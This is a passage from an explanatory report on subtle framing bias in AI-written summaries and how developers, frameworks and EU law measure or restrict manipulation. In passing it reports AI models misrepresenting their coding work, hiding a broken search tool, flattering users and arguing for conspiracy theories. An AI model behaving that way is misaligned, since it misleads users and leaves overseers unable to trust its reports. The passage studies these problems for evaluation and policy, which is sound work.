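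Having the model tag each answer as high or low confidence worked better. The table shows the effect on answers about recent news. The last two columns give Youden's J, where sensitivity is the rate of accepting true items and specificity is the rate of rejecting negated ones.

| Model | Both versions right, no tags | Both versions right, with tags | J, no tags | J, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
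| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 19% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 23% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 8% | 29% | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Two of the three models improved. Phi-3 stopped rejecting nearly everything and accepted 53% of true stories, up from 9%. Its J also rose, so it was better at telling true stories from false ones, not just more willing to accept stories. But only Phi-3 beat the 25% expected from tossing a coin, so none of these models would be a useful fact-checker without web search.

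The tags would do little to help readers decide which answers to check, because Llama-3-8B marked over 98% of its answers as high confidence, and Phi-3 marked over 95% of its answers on recent news that way. The benefit seems to come from the longer instructions or the new answer format, which a developer could keep without showing the tags to users.

### Telling the model to stick to the facts

A rule about accuracy has worked in experiments on people, although for a cruder problem than framing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered it when it argued against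 it. People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative.

Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A later correction also reversed the effect on people who had been misled. This is encouraging, given that warnings and explanations failed in the autocomplete experiments.

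This remedy works because the case for a conspiracy theory depends on false claims, and a model that has to avoid them runs out of arguments. Framing doesn't depend on false claims, so a slanted text such as the tablet summary can be entirely accurate. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, an accuracy prompt even made most models overgeneralise more. An instruction about emphasis would have to specify what a fair summary must include, such as the main point on each side and how many reviewers held it. A developer could check the output against that list, then test whether summaries that meet it shift readers' judgement less.

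### Google's threshold for manipulation

Fixes will leave some bias in place, so developers also need to decide how much they will accept. Google has set a threshold for deliberate manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* centres on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

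Google DeepMind (2026) still called this level exploratory in March 2026. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April, lists it as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. That excludes latent bias almost by definition, because a summariser can make headlamps sound slightly better than they are without anyone misusing it. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" change.

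Google published manipulation results with Gemini 3 Pro, using the method from Akbulut and colleagues' human experiments. It released the model even though the model had changed people's beliefs in those experiments, so a measurable change is evidently not enough to stop a release. This is defensible, since a persuasive model can also persuade people of true and useful things. But it means that passing the test is weak evidence that the model's everyday summaries are fair.

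The tests have since become a regular part of Google's releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes threat models for manipulation, an assessment of it against the critical level, and a round of testing by outsiders. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological threats, but none on manipulation.

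### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds for severe risks, dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. The company still tests for related problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports several comparisons with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol:

- In long conversations with simulated users, designed to be difficult, Astra broke the rules on emotional reliance less often. Those rules cover replies that encourage users to depend on the model.
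- In coding tasks chosen to tempt the model into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.
- When a task needed web search and the search tool was broken, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often.
- In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors.

Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but an assistant can flatter someone about a quarrel without encouraging them to return to the chatbot. The honesty tests cover false statements about the model's own work, which are a different problem from true but lopsided summaries.

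OpenAI warns that the rates from its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary traffic. A ratio such as four to one shows that the newer model is better on hard cases, but it doesn't show how often either model misleads anyone, and it could differ on easier cases. These scores are also not directly comparable with the rates measured in public assistants, because they are shares of cases chosen to be difficult.

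OpenAI's 2025 test for political bias has about 500 questions. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that the company never defines bias and that its criteria mainly target behaviours such as expressing personal opinions or amplifying a user's emotional language. The criticism is partly fair, because a model could improve its average score by sounding less opinionated while choosing the same facts. But one of the five criteria is one-sided coverage, which is close to framing by omission.

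Anthropic's system cards cover political even-handedness, and the June 2026 card also has sections on election integrity and on agents used for malicious influence campaigns. The newest models already score 99% for even-handedness, so that test can detect a decline but has little room to show improvement.

Outside researchers have tested whether models will argue for harmful positions when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up study, reports that in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade people of controversial or conspiratorial claims. Newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. These tests measure prompted bias, and they record only whether a model tries to persuade, which does not reliably predict how far people's beliefs move.

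Of all these tests, only Google's experiments measure people's beliefs, and none has people read ordinary output and then make a judgement.

### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some AI practices outright, and the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Article 5 begins with AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only when several conditions hold together:

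1. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same condition of significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome.

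The company does not have to intend the distortion, because the Act covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions, published in February 2025, add that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from feedback that rewards them, without anyone wanting it to. This could describe a sycophantic chatbot that learned flattery from users' ratings. But the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, and they list factors for judging whether harm is significant, such as its severity, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the people affected are.

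The tablet summary would fail almost all of these conditions. Leaving out praise to save space is hardly a purposefully manipulative technique, and a shopper who misses a decent tablet has not suffered significant harm. The default GPT-4o histories shifted opinions slightly, but the experiment recorded no decisions.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, applies earlier in the process. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation, along with three other named risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code covers beliefs as well as behaviour and is concerned with effects on large populations, so it is closer to the problem of biased summaries than Article 5 is. However, it describes the risk as a strategic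 distortion, which suggests that someone intends it.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for the safety frameworks that the code requires. Under the template, a developer compares its risk assessment results with preset tiers, checks how well its precautions work at the measured level of risk, and then decides whether to proceed. A developer could add a tier for unintended bias, but the procedure does not clearly require one.

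### Small shifts across many people

Harm that is trivial for each person can add up. If ten million shoppers each overpaid for a headlamp by the $1.80 that the purchase experiment suggests, they would lose $18 million in total, but no single shopper would have a case for significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue for studying mild harms in experiments because low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to add up the losses, but it would still have to show a manipulative technique.

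The case for wider rules is that readers rarely notice a slant, so they can't be expected to complain or switch to another assistant. Users even gave more approval than average to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially distorting. Competition might therefore reward the bias instead of correcting it.

One argument against wider rules is that the effects may not occur outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that current models out-persuade expert humans in studies but argues that there is no evidence that this happens in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. This is a strong objection to alarm about AI propaganda, but a weaker one to concern about small unintended shifts, which would be very hard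 to detect in the real world even if they existed. If an assistant moved its users' opinions by a tenth of a point over a year, researchers looking at surveys would probably mistake it for an ordinary change in public mood.

A more serious problem is that a ban needs a standard of neutrality. Induced bias exists only relative to a reference text, and people disagree about which text is fair. A regulator that chose the reference text for a history of a strike would be deciding how companies may describe politics. Summaries also have to leave things out, so a broad rule could make nearly every summary a potential offence. Current measurements are unreliable enough that a company could be accused of changing the tone of 15% of reviews when most of those cases were the model judge's errors.

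Other laws already cover some of the gap. EU consumer law is a much better fit for a shop's review summaries, because it prohibits traders from misleading people by omission if this is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase, and it does not require significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections. That duty could cover a summary above search results but might not cover the same text in a separate chatbot. Requiring large assistants to measure and publish their rates of biased output, with the method, would close part of this difference without making a regulator judge each summary.

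### An incident without a victim

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. It separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it might. The monitor lists the history experiment by Shu and colleagues as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions*, because the opinion shifts were measured. The entry describes those shifts as a subtle, indirect harm to communities.

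That is a generous reading of the evidence. The people whose opinions shifted were volunteers in an experiment, the average shift barely reached statistical significance, and nobody showed that it lasted beyond the survey. "Hazard" would be the better label, since the experiment shows what could happen to ordinary users. The entry also carries little authority, because an AI system wrote the explanation and the OECD notes that the monitor's information does not represent its official views. Anyone who uses the monitor to count harms from biased text should check whether an entry describes an event or a study.

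### Using a measured share in a release decision

The safest use of the share of altered texts is to compare a new model with the one it would replace. Both models summarise the same texts, and the same judge labels the summaries. Some of the judge's errors then cancel out, although each model's summaries still need their own human labels. The developer should decide what difference is acceptable before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

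A tester who compares models by the share alone can still choose the wrong one. In the invented example below, a mild shift in tone changes the decisions of 2 in every 100 readers, and a reversal between positive and negative changes the decisions of 30.

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a mild change of tone | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Summaries with a reversal | 1.5% | 3.0% |
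| All changed summaries | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Altered decisions per 1,000 readers | 7.4 | 11.2 |

The new model changes fewer summaries but misleads about 50% more readers. A developer who looked only at the total share of summaries changed would release it. Developers therefore need to combine the share of each kind of change with its measured effect on readers, which requires experiments on people. They could run these experiments once, use the results for several versions, and repeat them when the product or its users change. Detecting the rise in reversals from 1.5% to 3% would take about 1,500 summaries from each model, far fewer than most companies could collect in a day.

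The test texts should come from real use, in the proportions in which people read them. OpenAI already does something similar for coding. It says it ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use and compared the misbehaviour it found with the earlier model's. Using the same method with requests for news and review summaries would give a rate of biased output much closer to what users will encounter than deliberately hard questions would.

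A comparison of summarisers also needs to account for length, because a longer summary has more room for both praise and blame. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length. On one test, Astra scored 68.2 with answers that averaged 3,185 characters. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which lowers the score to 64.7. A developer could make a similar adjustment or give both models the same length limit.

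User satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing for bias. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, although trials with users before the release had looked positive. Failing a bias test therefore has to be enough to block a release, even if users like the model.
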